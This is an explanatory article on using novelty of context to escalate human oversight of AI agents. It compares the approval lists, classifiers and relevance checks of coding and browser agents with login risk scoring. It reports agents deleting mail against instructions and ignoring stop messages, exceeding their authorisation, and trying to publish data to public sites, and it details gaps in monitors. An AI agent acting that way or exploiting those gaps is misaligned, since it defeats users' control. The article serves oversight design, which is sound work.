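# Novelty of context as a trigger for escalating human oversight of AI agents

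## What makes a context new, and what escalation means

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment interface. Agents take far more actions than people can review, so those who deploy them need a rule for choosing the few to review before the agent carries them out. One option is to use novelty, applying extra scrutiny when the agent is about to act on something it has no history with. Websites similarly apply extra checks to logins from unfamiliar devices, as banks do to payments to new recipients.

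A case from February 2026 shows both the appeal of the rule and its limits. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort a small test inbox for weeks before she pointed it at her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting anyway and continued after she sent three orders to stop from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it to stop it. In its apology, quoted by Landymore in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

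The agent was doing the same kind of task for the same user, but in a new inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, describes the case as a pilot on a toy list that did not carry over to the full-sized one. The difference that mattered seems to have been size. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the software around the model replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. According to Yue, the real inbox triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

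Yue was not sure this fully explained the incident. She had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her wondering whether she had missed one. Her messages also failed to stop the agent. Ferreira, writing for Tom's Hardware, reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", but none of the messages in her screenshot consisted of that word alone.

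Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation 100 times with an open-weight model, a mailbox and the same kind of instruction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, prompted only to carry on, it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had dropped the rule and 2 of the 25 in which the summary had kept it. The mailbox stayed the same throughout, so losing an instruction can lead an agent to act without approval even when its context has not changed.

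The instructions lost are also mostly those that restrain the agent. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of its goal and progress by rereading its files, but a rule that the user typed once may not be written down anywhere else.

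So newness was at most an indirect cause of Yue's trouble, but a usable warning sign. A check in the software outside the model does not depend on what the summary keeps, so it could have stopped the first deletion in the real inbox. But the agent presumably began by reading the inbox, and a check that treated the inbox as familiar from then on would have let every deletion through.

### New according to which record

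A context is the resource, counterparty or environment that an action touches. It is different from a model's "context window", which is the text the model can take in at once. First contact is an agent's first action on a given resource, with a given counterparty or in a given environment.

An agent that pays a company's invoices can make three first contacts while handling one routine invoice. Suppose the invoice comes from a supplier the agent has never paid, which makes the supplier a new counterparty. The matching purchase order is in a database the agent has never queried, so the database is a new resource. The company has also moved some of its accounts to a second bank, whose portal is a new environment for the agent.

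A context is new when a stated record contains few or no earlier cases like it. The record has to be stated because there are at least three candidates: the deployment's log of past actions, the user's approvals and the model's training data. A context can be familiar in one of these and new in another. For example, a coding agent's model has been trained on enormous amounts of material from and about GitHub, the code-hosting service, and the log may show months of pushing code to the company's repository there. Publishing on GitHub would still be new by the user's approvals if nobody had ever told the agent that it could. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that tried to share a script for debugging by composing a command to post it as a Gist, a snippet hosted on GitHub. Anthropic's checks are designed to block this, since the user may regard the script as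 confidential.

A context can also be new in one sense and still be authorized. The company's in-house ledger appears in no training data, but the invoice agent may query it every day with full permission. A supplier whom the finance manager named this morning is missing from the log, but an approval covers it.

Approval usually covers a kind of action in a context, and seldom the whole context. In one task from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user allows an agent to consult a forum about a compilation error. The agent posts a reply there containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. A novelty check that recorded only destinations would have missed this post, because the agent was allowed to use the forum. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2%. The rate was 14.0% in runs where the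 agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in the others. This is only an association, and the simulated user refused any out-of-bounds proposal, so some of the difference probably reflects those refusals rather than general caution in agents that ask.

The three records also differ in how hard they are to consult. Software can search a log. Deciding whether "pay this month's invoices" covers a supplier nobody mentioned takes judgement about what the user meant. The exception is when there is a standing approval, which lets later actions of the same kind run without a new question. Deployers usually can't see a commercial model's training data, so they have to estimate indirectly whether an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on.

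### Why newness might matter

One reason to escalate in a new context is that nobody has watched the agent work there, so its competence is untested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, which suggests keeping them strict where it has not yet done so. It is hard to decide how far a track record applies to new conditions. Yue's weeks of success with a small inbox were poor evidence of how the agent would handle a large one. Similarly, a thousand clean payments through one bank's portal suggest that the invoice agent can read an invoice, but they are much weaker evidence that it can fill in a second bank's form, where the date field may require the month first.

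A new context also tends to come without any sign of authorisation. Anthropic tells the model that checks its coding agent's actions to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. This rule is deliberately conservative, but it works against the purpose of broad instructions, which people give to avoid naming every step.

An unfamiliar destination can also be a sign of an attack. Text planted in a web page or file can hijack an agent, which is known as prompt injection, and an attacker who wants data or money will often direct the agent to a server or bank account it has never used. Anthropic blocks sending data to services the user never specified by default. Novelty is an imperfect sign, though, because honest businesses regularly take on new suppliers and attackers can collect stolen text through ordinary services such as GitHub.

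The last reason is the effect of surprise on the person. Zhang and colleagues open with a user who asks for suggestions about her inbox and finds that the agent has already archived and deleted things. Nothing important is gone, but she has lost some control over what happens in her name. Surprise also makes oversight harder, because people watch the places where they expect something to happen. An accountant who does not know that the agent has begun paying from a second bank will not look at that bank's statement.

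One of these reasons can apply when the others do not. For example, when the finance manager names a supplier in the morning's instructions, the payment is authorised and expected, but the bank details on the emailed invoice may still be a fraudster's.

### Novelty, stakes, irreversibility and uncertainty

Most published advice on when an agent should stop and ask leaves novelty out. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) escalates an action if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, it is irreversible, or it costs more than a set budget. *Think Before You Act* (2026) escalates actions that are prohibited, irreversible, or still of doubtful permissibility after the agent has reasoned about them. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact.

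Novelty is separate from stakes, reversibility and uncertainty. For the invoice agent, a first order of printer paper from a new shop is new but trivial, while the quarterly rent is familiar but large and hard to recover. A first read-only query to the new database is also new, but it changes nothing. Two invoices with the same number from a supplier of ten years present nothing new, yet the agent should be unsure whether to pay both.

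Novelty may need a term of its own, because an agent may not become less confident in an unfamiliar context. If its confidence stays high, a confidence threshold won't trigger escalation. In one of the sessions that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had recast the job as deleting promotional and spam mail, so an agent working from that summary had little to be unsure about.

A rule requiring approval for irreversible actions would have caught Yue's deletions, if it counted moving mail to the trash as irreversible. It would also have interrupted her at every approved deletion in the toy inbox, for weeks. Too many prompts cause what *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls approval fatigue, in which users click approve by reflex. I think the better case for novelty is that it could help limit the number of prompts when used alongside stakes and irreversibility.

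### The ladder of responses

Escalation means moving an action to stricter review before it runs. The reviewer is whoever then allows or blocks it, a person or another model. For the invoice agent's first payment to a new supplier, the possible responses run roughly from cheap to costly:

1. Log it. The payment goes out and someone reads the record later. Strictly this is not escalation, since the review comes after the act.
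2. Have a second model check the payment before it runs.
3. Ask a person, and wait for the answer.
4. Hold the payment until some condition is met, such as a phone call to the supplier to confirm the account number.
5. Refuse it.

Real systems combine these levels of escalation. In Anthropic's coding agent, a second model judges the riskier actions, and after three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and escalates to the user. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reviewing actions afterward as a separate common pattern, alongside requiring approval before each consequential action and halting on specific risk signals.

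In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that a choice between allow and deny is too coarse for agents and proposes six kinds of interruption: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Narrowing, which lets the agent proceed with fewer powers, suits first contacts well. For example, the invoice agent could have read-only access to the new database for its first week. Rolling back suits them less because it requires a compensating action, which may not exist for a transfer to a fraudster's account. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine but has not run the full design against a live agent.

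The right level of escalation depends on which reason for concern applies. A second model can check that the agent filled in the new portal's form correctly, but it cannot supply authorisation that nobody gave, and it may also be poor at recognising whether anybody gave it. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its checking model had let through, it found that the model had identified the danger in most of them but had misread something the user said as consent to more than it covered.

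### How often a novelty check is right

Judging such a check requires three quantities. In an invented example, the invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a year, and 10 of them are harmful because the invoice was forged or the agent paid it twice. The base rate, which is the share of actions that are harmful before any check is applied, is 0.1%. Of the 10,000 payments, 400 are first payments to a supplier, including 7 of the 10 harmful ones.

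A rule that escalates every first payment to a supplier flags 7 of the 10 harmful payments. If the reviewer recognises all seven as harmful, the rule's recall, the share of harmful actions it catches, is 70%. Its false negatives are the other three, which are duplicate payments to old suppliers. It also flags 393 of the 9,990 harmless payments, a false positive rate of 3.9%.

By these figures newness is strong evidence. A first payment is more than fifty times as likely to be harmful as a later one (7 in 400 against 3 in 9,600). The reviewer will nonetheless find nothing wrong in 393 cases out of 400. Both follow from the same formula:

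share of flagged actions that are harmful = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Because harm is this rare, most flagged payments are harmless, even though the rule flags only a small share of harmless payments. If only one payment in 10,000 were harmful and the other two rates stayed the same, the reviewer would check about 560 flagged payments for each harmful one.

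A stricter filter on the flags reduces false alarms but can let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic's fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower check on whatever the first one flagged cut that to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of only 52 real cases. For the invoice agent, whether seven caught payments justify 393 needless questions depends on how much a bad payment costs, how much of the reviewer's time a question takes, and whether the reviewer is still reading carefully by the end of the year.

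## How coding and browser agents treat unfamiliar destinations

Several coding and browser agents in use in 2026 apply extra scrutiny when they first contact some destinations. In their makers' documentation, however, a "new" website or domain usually means one missing from a list of approved destinations. That list records the destinations a user or administrator has permitted, which can differ from those the agent has contacted.

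### Codex: a list of domains

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses its commands can reach. A separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can read and edit files and run commands in the project folder, but those commands have no network access. A command that needs the network requires approval whatever its destination, so the default settings don't distinguish familiar sites from unfamiliar ones.

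Rules about domains can make an agent treat unfamiliar destinations differently from expected ones. OpenAI (2026) published sample rules for its own staff, which allow expected destinations, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar domains. The sample rules allow Microsoft's login site and every subdomain of openai.com, and they block pastebin.com, where anyone can publish text.

Suppose an engineer works under these rules with network access switched on, and asks Codex why a program keeps crashing. Codex runs a command to download a debugging tool from tools.example.net, which is on neither list. The request then goes through these steps:

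1. The command's traffic passes through a proxy, a program that compares each address with the rules. A blocked address stays blocked even if another rule allows it. An allowed address goes through without review, unless it turns out to lead to a private network. The proxy finds no rule for tools.example.net and stops the request.
2. Codex asks for approval. By default the question goes to the user, who can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the session.
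3. OpenAI's staff settings send the question to a second agent instead. As OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, this reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the relevant tool calls with their output, and the exact action awaiting approval. It does not see the first agent's hidden reasoning.
4. The reviewer rates the risk and how clearly the user authorised the action. Low and medium risks can go ahead if the policy allows them, high risks need enough authorisation, and critical ones never pass. If the review fails or runs out of time, the command does not run.
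5. After an approval, the download starts. After a denial, the software instructs Codex to find a safer way or ask the user, and not to work around the refusal. Three denials in a row end the agent's turn, as do ten within the last fifty reviews.

An unfamiliar domain triggers a review but is not in itself a reason to refuse the request. The reviewer's policy covers data theft, attempts to find credentials, weakened security and destructive actions, so the reviewer can approve a harmless download from an obscure site.

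The proxy is also optional. If a user turns on network access and leaves the proxy off, commands can reach any address without an approval prompt. For web search, Codex by default uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, so looking something up does not contact the site itself.

### Claude Code: a description of what is trusted

In auto mode, a model known as the classifier checks the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

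- Tier 1 covers tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with whatever the user has chosen always to allow. These run without review.
- Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without review, because developers can inspect them later through version control.
- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web fetches, external tools and changes to files outside the project. The classifier checks each of these before it runs.

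Codex reviews the download from tools.example.net because the domain is not on its list. Claude Code would review the same command because it is a shell command, and it would normally review a download from the company's own server too. In Claude Code, a destination's familiarity affects the classifier's verdict but not whether the classifier reviews the command.

The classifier's verdict depends partly on the "environment" setting, which lists the repositories, cloud storage and domains that count as inside the organisation. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier by default treats only the working folder and the remote copies configured for its repository as inside the organisation. It blocks writing to the team's cloud storage, for example, until someone adds that storage to the setting. The entries are in ordinary prose, such as a sample that lists a company's account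 on a code-hosting server "and all repos under it".

Block rules then cover actions that cross the boundary, such as running code from an outside repository or searching stored credentials for one that works. The user can lift some blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" permits overwriting the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. No instruction in the conversation can permit sending code or secrets outside. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode, run the command by hand, or add the destination to the setting that defines what counts as outside.

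Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier refused and asked the user what to do next. A novelty check should catch this kind of case, because the destination changed while the task stayed the same. The classifier needed no history to catch it, because a public site was outside the boundary from the start.

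On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. The change extends auto mode beyond programming, where the default boundary is easy to draw because the agent starts in a repository. Tasks such as planning a trip or sorting receipts have no obvious equivalent to the repository.

### Browser agents: one site at a time

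Browser agents come closest to asking about each first contact. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a version of Codex that works in the user's own browser, with the user's logins, and asks before it interacts with each new website. Codex identifies a site by its host, such as example.com. The user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. If the user later removes a site from the allowed list, Codex asks again, even if it has visited the site many times. With Auto-review on, the second agent can answer these questions for the user.

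According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, a company's administrators can block all sites except those they name, or allow all sites except those they name. An ordinary approval lasts for either one turn (the work that follows a single user message) or one conversation. Administrators also decide whether users can save permanent approvals.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode for its browser agent in which Claude first writes a plan listing the websites it expects to use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can work on those sites but has to ask about any others. The user therefore approves the expected sites together, while already thinking about the task, and a site that was not in the plan stands out.

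The automatic mode described in the guide drops this step, so a site missing from the plan may not trigger a question as it would in manual mode. Claude instead checks each action for safety problems, such as signs of data theft or prompt injection, and continues unless it finds one. Other triggers depend on the kind of site. Claude asks before it opens financial sites, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

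Google's agent in the Chrome browser relies less on lists. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that Chrome keeps a set of permitted origins (roughly, site addresses) for each session. When the agent tries to open an origin outside the set, a separate model checks whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. That model receives no untrusted web content, so a malicious page cannot send it instructions directly. If the origin is relevant, Chrome adds it to the set and opens the page.

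This is a check on first contact within each session, since the set does not carry over to the next. It also tests whether the site is relevant to the task, which a fixed list or a history of past visits cannot show. A shop that the user has never visited can pass during a search for T-shirts, while a familiar social network may not. For banking, medical and other sensitive sites, Chrome also uses a fixed list and asks the user to confirm. Because that check depends on the list, it presumably applies to every visit to the user's own bank, not just the first.

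Products also differ in how much one approval covers. In Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, approving https://example.com for Copilot's web fetches does not cover its subdomains or http://example.com, the unencrypted version, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. An older component, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, also splits each fetch into two approvals. The first lets the agent contact the site, which could leak data, and the second lets it read the reply, which could contain an injected instruction.

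### Unfamiliar folders and tools

A project folder can be an unfamiliar context too, because it may contain files that specify what an agent should run. Claude Code shows a trust dialog when a user starts it in a folder they have not trusted, and it usually saves the answer for that folder. Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

Folders can also bring in outside tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a program called an MCP server offers the agent a set of actions, such as querying a database or filing a bug report. A project's files can name servers for the agent to start, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project may connect the agent to a server that neither of them has used before.

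Claude Code asks the user to approve a project's MCP servers separately from the project folder. In VS Code, the servers inherit the user's trust in the folder, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that they can then start without another prompt. One approval therefore covers both an unfamiliar folder and its unfamiliar servers, though the user may have been thinking only of the folder.

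Servers from other sources can require a separate trust decision. VS Code may prompt the user again after a server's configuration changes, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. This is one of the few triggers that treat a familiar context as new because it has changed. If approval depended only on the server's name, it would still apply after the server was changed to run a different program.

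Even after a server is approved, an agent may still need approval for individual tool calls. Codex can ask before calls to a tool described as having side effects, and it always requires approval for actions labelled as destructive. These prompts depend on the tool maker's descriptions, so the first call to a wrongly labelled tool could go through unnoticed.

### On the list, or done before?

Most of these triggers depend on whether a destination is on an approved list, rather than on whether the agent has used it before. The two tests often give the same result, since people tend to approve what they use, but an approved destination can be new to the agent, and a destination it has used before can be missing from the list.

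An allowlist can cover destinations and actions that are new to an agent. OpenAI's sample rules allow every subdomain of openai.com, so Codex could contact a newly created one without asking for approval. That is probably harmless on a company's own domain but riskier elsewhere. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* allows every subdomain of github.com, including api.github.com, which accepts new Gists. Anthropic's classifier treats publishing a Gist as a possible leak, but under these network rules an agent could publish its first one without asking for approval. A history of the agent's past actions would show that it had never published a Gist, provided the history recorded more than destinations.

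Conversely, a familiar site may not be on the list. Suppose an employee asks Codex every morning, in a new conversation, to copy figures from the same supplier's website. If the company limits approvals to one conversation and does not let employees save them, Codex treats the site as new and asks for approval every morning, even after a year, when the log contains some 250 visits.

A list is more useful than a log for checking whether the agent has permission, because somebody made a decision about each entry. The log is more useful when the concern is whether the agent has managed the task before, or whether its presence on a site would surprise anyone. In the supplier example, the daily question does little to test the agent's competence, but it confirms that the employee still wants the agent there.

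A list of trusted destinations is also easier to protect from the agent than a log of past visits. GitHub (2026) does not let agents in VS Code grant themselves site permissions in the browser. Anthropic's classifier ignores any environment entries it finds in the project folder, since a downloaded repository could otherwise mark its own servers as trusted. But the agent adds to a log whenever it acts, so if an injected instruction once sent it to an attacker's server, a system relying on a simple log would treat that server as familiar the next time.

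### What each design costs

| Design | Setup | First contacts it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of domains (Codex) | Someone writes the list; with no allowed entries, Codex blocks every domain request | New hosts under a wildcard; new uses of an allowed host |
| Described boundary (Claude Code) | Someone describes the trusted repositories, storage and services | Parts of the project the agent has never edited; new repositories in a trusted account |
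| Approval for each site (Codex and Claude in Chrome) | None in advance, but a question for each site | New kinds of action on an approved site |
| Relevance to the task (Google's agent in Chrome) | None for the user; Google maintains the list of sensitive sites | New sites that fit the task |

Some products reduce the number of missed cases by also asking the user before certain actions. Claude in Chrome asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation, even on a site the user has chosen to always allow. Google's agent tries to pause before a purchase or a message, so it should still ask before buying from a new shop that passed the relevance check.

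Lists that take less work to set up tend to miss more unfamiliar destinations. A wildcard, for example, saves an administrator from naming fifty subdomains, but it also admits any others under the same domain. OpenAI advises customers who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to keep approving them. It recommends narrow additions because broad ones can remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard.

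Anthropic suggests that customers build up the description in stages, starting with their code-hosting account and main internal services, which removes the most common false alarms. They can then add domains and storage, and fill in the rest as blocks occur. In the meantime, blocks will stop the agent from doing some legitimate work. A user could instead state a limit in the conversation, such as "don't push until I review", but Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it, as seems to have happened to Yue's instruction to wait. Compaction does not remove a written rule that forces a prompt.

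Claude Code can also draft the description. Its setup command reads the project's files and settings, along with the hosts, storage and command names from the agent's recent sessions there, and proposes entries for the user to accept or discard as a whole. The user's approval matters because recent sessions show only that the agent used a destination, and a user who accepts a long draft without reading it may approve one they should have questioned.

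A check based on the agent's past requests would not need a list of approved destinations, and much of the data already exists. Codex, for example, can export a log of the requests its proxy allowed or denied. But every destination would be new on the first day, so the check would prompt the user as often as one with an empty list. The prompts would become less frequent only as the log filled up, and the check would then need another way to detect that a user had withdrawn permission for a site the agent had often visited.

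## Scoring unfamiliar logins and access requests

Large websites already compare human users' logins with earlier ones to the same account, even when the password is correct. If the device or location is unfamiliar, the site may ask for a code sent by text message or email. Security researchers call this risk-based authentication, and it is the best-measured example of novelty triggering a check. A thief with a stolen password presents valid credentials, so only the circumstances of the login can reveal the theft, and the same difficulty arises with agents.

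### How common overall, how common for this user

Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published the first public evaluation of such a system, using data from LinkedIn. They start from the odds that a login is an attack. Call the account u and the login's features x, such as its network address and browser. By Bayes' theorem,

P(attack | x, u) ÷ P(legitimate | x, u) = [P(x, u | attack) ÷ P(x, u | legitimate)] × [P(attack) ÷ P(legitimate)]

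The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of this combination of account and features in an attack with its probability in a legitimate login. The second bracket is the same for every login, so a site can include it in the threshold. If the site knew the probabilities in the first bracket exactly, no other test would catch more attacks at the same false positive rate.

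In practice the site has to estimate them from very little data. Even a legitimate user seldom repeats the same pair of address and browser, and attacks on any one account are rarer still. Freeman and colleagues therefore assume that the features are independent, so that each contributes its own factor to the score. They also assume that an attacker's address and browser do not depend on whose account is under attack. That is reasonable for someone working through a stolen list of passwords, but not for someone who has studied the victim. With these assumptions, and leaving out a constant, the factor for a single feature value x becomes

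P(attack | x) × P(x) ÷ P(x | u, legitimate)

The first term is the value's reputation, for example how often an address has been involved in abuse. The rest measures novelty by dividing how common the value is across all logins by how common it is in this user's own. Suppose 20% of all logins come from a certain browser. The ratio is 0.25 for a user who logs in with it 80% of the time and 20 for a user who has logged in with it 1% of the time.

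The full score multiplies these factors together and then adjusts for the account. If every account is equally likely to be attacked, the adjustment is the average number of logins per account divided by the number of logins for this account. Someone who rarely logs in therefore starts with a higher score, before the site considers any feature of the login.

The site compares the score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower one, the site lets the user in. If it is above the upper one, the site blocks the login even though the password is correct. If it is in between, the site asks for more evidence, such as a code sent to the user's phone, so that it doesn't have to admit or refuse someone on weak evidence.

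### Values the site has never seen

The formula is undefined for a new value. If a user has never logged in from an address, the address's frequency in that user's history is zero, and the score requires dividing by zero.

Freeman and colleagues solve this with smoothing, a technique that statistical language models use to handle word sequences absent from their training data. Smoothing moves a little probability from known values to unseen ones. With N past logins and an assumed M unseen values, each unseen value gets a probability of 1 ÷ (N + M).

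In the paper's example, a user has logged in nine times from nine different addresses, and the model assumes three unseen ones. Each unseen address gets a probability of 1 ÷ (9 + 3), or 1/12, and the probability of each known address falls from 1/9 to 1/12. That makes sense for this history, since someone who has never used an address twice will probably log in from a new one next time.

Smoothing alone would treat a café down the road and a server on another continent as equally new. To separate them, the model backs off to a broader category when it has no data on a narrow one. If it has never seen the address, it uses the internet provider, and if it has never seen the provider either, it uses the country. A second example in the paper spreads the nine logins over five providers and three countries, and assumes nine unseen addresses in all:

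| Where the new address comes from | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The provider behind three of the nine logins | 3/9 × 1/4 | 8.3% |
| A new provider in the country behind five of the logins | 5/9 × 1/8 | 6.9% |
| A new country | 1/18 | 5.6% |

In the first row, 3/9 is the provider's share of past logins, and 1/4 reflects its three known addresses plus one assumed unseen one. (A final rescaling, left out here, makes all the probabilities add up to one.)

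Logins now get different probabilities depending on how new they are, but the differences are small. A login from a new country is rated half as probable as one from a known address, and Freeman and colleagues thought the real difference in risk was much larger. They got better results by assuming that each provider or country had as many unseen addresses as the site had already seen there. With everything else unchanged, this raised recall from 43% to 88% at a 10% false positive rate. The result therefore depended heavily on how many unseen values they assumed, which can't be read directly from any log.

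### What the score caught at LinkedIn

The test used a year of LinkedIn data. The first six months supplied the login histories. The second six months supplied about 300,000 legitimate logins, the attempts from one botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and a set of accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. The model used only two features, the network address and the text a browser sends to identify itself.

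Its AUC was 0.96, which means that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen legitimate login 96% of the time. A threshold that flagged 10% of legitimate logins caught 89% of the attacks, compared with 44% using the address alone and 47% using the browser alone.

The 89% also combines two different kinds of attack. The model caught 95% of the botnet's attempts but 77% of the compromised accounts. A simpler rule, which flags any login from a country new to the account, caught 99% of the botnet's attempts but fewer than 7% of the compromised accounts, while flagging only 3.7% of legitimate logins. The comparison on compromised accounts is a little unfair to the simpler rule, because those accounts had by definition got past LinkedIn's existing defences, which already checked the country.

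Freeman and colleagues also simulated an attacker who copied the victim's browser and used an address in the victim's country. The model still caught 74% of these logins, mostly because of the reputation term. When the researchers gave every address and browser the same reputation, the model caught only 19%, so novelty by itself was weak evidence against an attacker who imitates the user.

### How often legitimate users pay for it

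Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, measured how often an individual user would have to prove who they are, which a false positive rate doesn't show. Their data came from Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, and covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts over a year, of which 12.5 million succeeded. They used the same score without the reputation term, set the threshold to block a chosen share of attackers, and replayed the legitimate logins to count the interruptions.

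All their attackers had the victim's password. The naive attacker logged in from anywhere in the world, the VPN attacker from the victim's country, and the targeted attacker from a likely location with a likely device and browser. The table gives the number of logins per extra check for a typical user with twelve past logins:

| Share of attackers blocked | Naive | VPN | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
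| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Stopping 99.9% of targeted attackers instead of 95% means asking the user for extra verification at two logins out of three instead of one in six. Most sites would not need to do this, because 97% of the attacks that Wiefling and colleagues identified came from a different country than the victim, which makes them easy to detect.

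For the fourth attacker, the researchers replayed 87 real, successful takeovers found by Telenor's security team, as examples of attackers who knew a great deal about their victims. Blocking 68 of the 87 required one extra check every six logins for a user with twelve past logins. Blocking 72 required more than one check every two logins, and blocking 78 required a check at every login. By that point, the attackers' logins looked so much like the owners' that the score could hardly separate them.

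Telenor's average user, however, had logged in only about four times that year, and users with short login histories were interrupted more often. Wiefling and colleagues counted a setup as stable once it interrupted the typical user at fewer than half of logins. To meet that standard while blocking 99.5% of targeted attackers, the setup needed a record of eight past logins per user, or four if the user logged in daily.

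With the threshold set to block 99% of VPN and targeted attackers, daily users faced a check at every fourth login. People who logged in weekly or less often faced one almost every time, because they had updated a browser, replaced a phone or received a new network address between visits. To reduce checks on the least frequent users to about the rate for daily users, Telenor would have had to accept blocking 97% of targeted attackers instead of 99.5%.

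The site's overall login history also affects how well scoring works. When the researchers kept less than six months of logins and aimed to block at least 99% of targeted attackers, even daily users faced a check at almost every login. The researchers also tried adding a reputation term based on how often each address or browser appeared in failed logins. This made the system worse because attackers had mostly chosen popular browsers, so the score penalised everyone else who used them. LinkedIn's reputation scores, which drew on records of abuse across the site, had helped.

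### Exact matches

The approval lists in coding and browser agents are closer to a cruder login check, which counts how many of a login's features exactly match something in the user's history. *What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021) compared this check with the statistical score, using 9,555 logins to an e-learning site by 780 medical students. Most of the students lived in the same city, so they often had similar network addresses.

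The exact-match model had to interrupt a typical student with twelve past logins on more than half of their logins to block about 98% of targeted attackers. The statistical score blocked the same share while interrupting that student on one login in twelve. At its next possible threshold setting, the exact-match model blocked only 75% of targeted attackers.

The jump is so large because three features allow only four scores (zero, one, two or three matches). At Telenor, moving to the next setting likewise cut the share of blocked attackers from about 96% to 53%. An agent's list of approved sites uses one feature and allows only two scores, so an administrator who finds it too strict can only add entries or switch it off.

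Not every large service reacts to a login just because something about it is new. Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, logged in to test accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook from new places and with altered device settings, and many of the changes triggered no reaction. Google's reaction often depended on whether the account had required a phone number at creation.

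### From logins to an agent's actions

To score an agent's actions in this way, a deployer would replace the address and browser with the tool used, the host contacted, the class of data carried and the recipient. When one of these is unfamiliar, the score can fall back on a broader category. For an email address, that could be the organisation it belongs to, then whether that organisation is a supplier, a customer or neither. For a host, it could be the type of service, such as code hosting.

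Suppose the invoice agent has sent 100 emails, 90 of them to suppliers, including 40 to one large supplier. The deployer assumes there are 10 unseen addresses at the large supplier, 100 among all suppliers and 1,000 in total. A new address at the large supplier gets a score of 40/100 × 1/50, or 0.8%. An address at a new supplier gets 90/100 × 1/190, or about 0.5%. An address outside any supplier gets 1/1,100, or about 0.09%. A list of approved addresses would stop all three emails, but with the score, the deployer could let the first through and review the last.

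That covers only how common the value is for this agent. The ratio also depends on how common the value is overall, which is harder to measure for agents. LinkedIn could compare each member with everyone else on the site, but a company that runs only one agent has only that agent's log. The two frequencies are then equal, and the ratio is 1 for every action. The company would need logs from other agents, perhaps pooled by the vendor.

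Even with pooled logs, the ratio can give a dangerous value a low score. It rates an unfamiliar value as more suspicious if the value is common elsewhere, on the assumption that attackers resemble the general population. That assumption fits a password thief with an ordinary browser. But an attacker who hijacks an agent to steal data might have it send the data to a domain registered last week that no agent has contacted. Because the domain is rare everywhere, it would score lower than a popular file-sharing site that was equally new to this agent. Only a reputation term, based on something like the domain's age, would correct this.

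An agent's work also changes more than a person's devices do. Someone may use the same laptop and phone for three years, while a coding agent may need a different package registry, database or documentation site for each task. An agent that pays invoices every day resembles Telenor's daily users, but a general assistant that gets a different project each week is more like the monthly users, whose logins almost always looked new.

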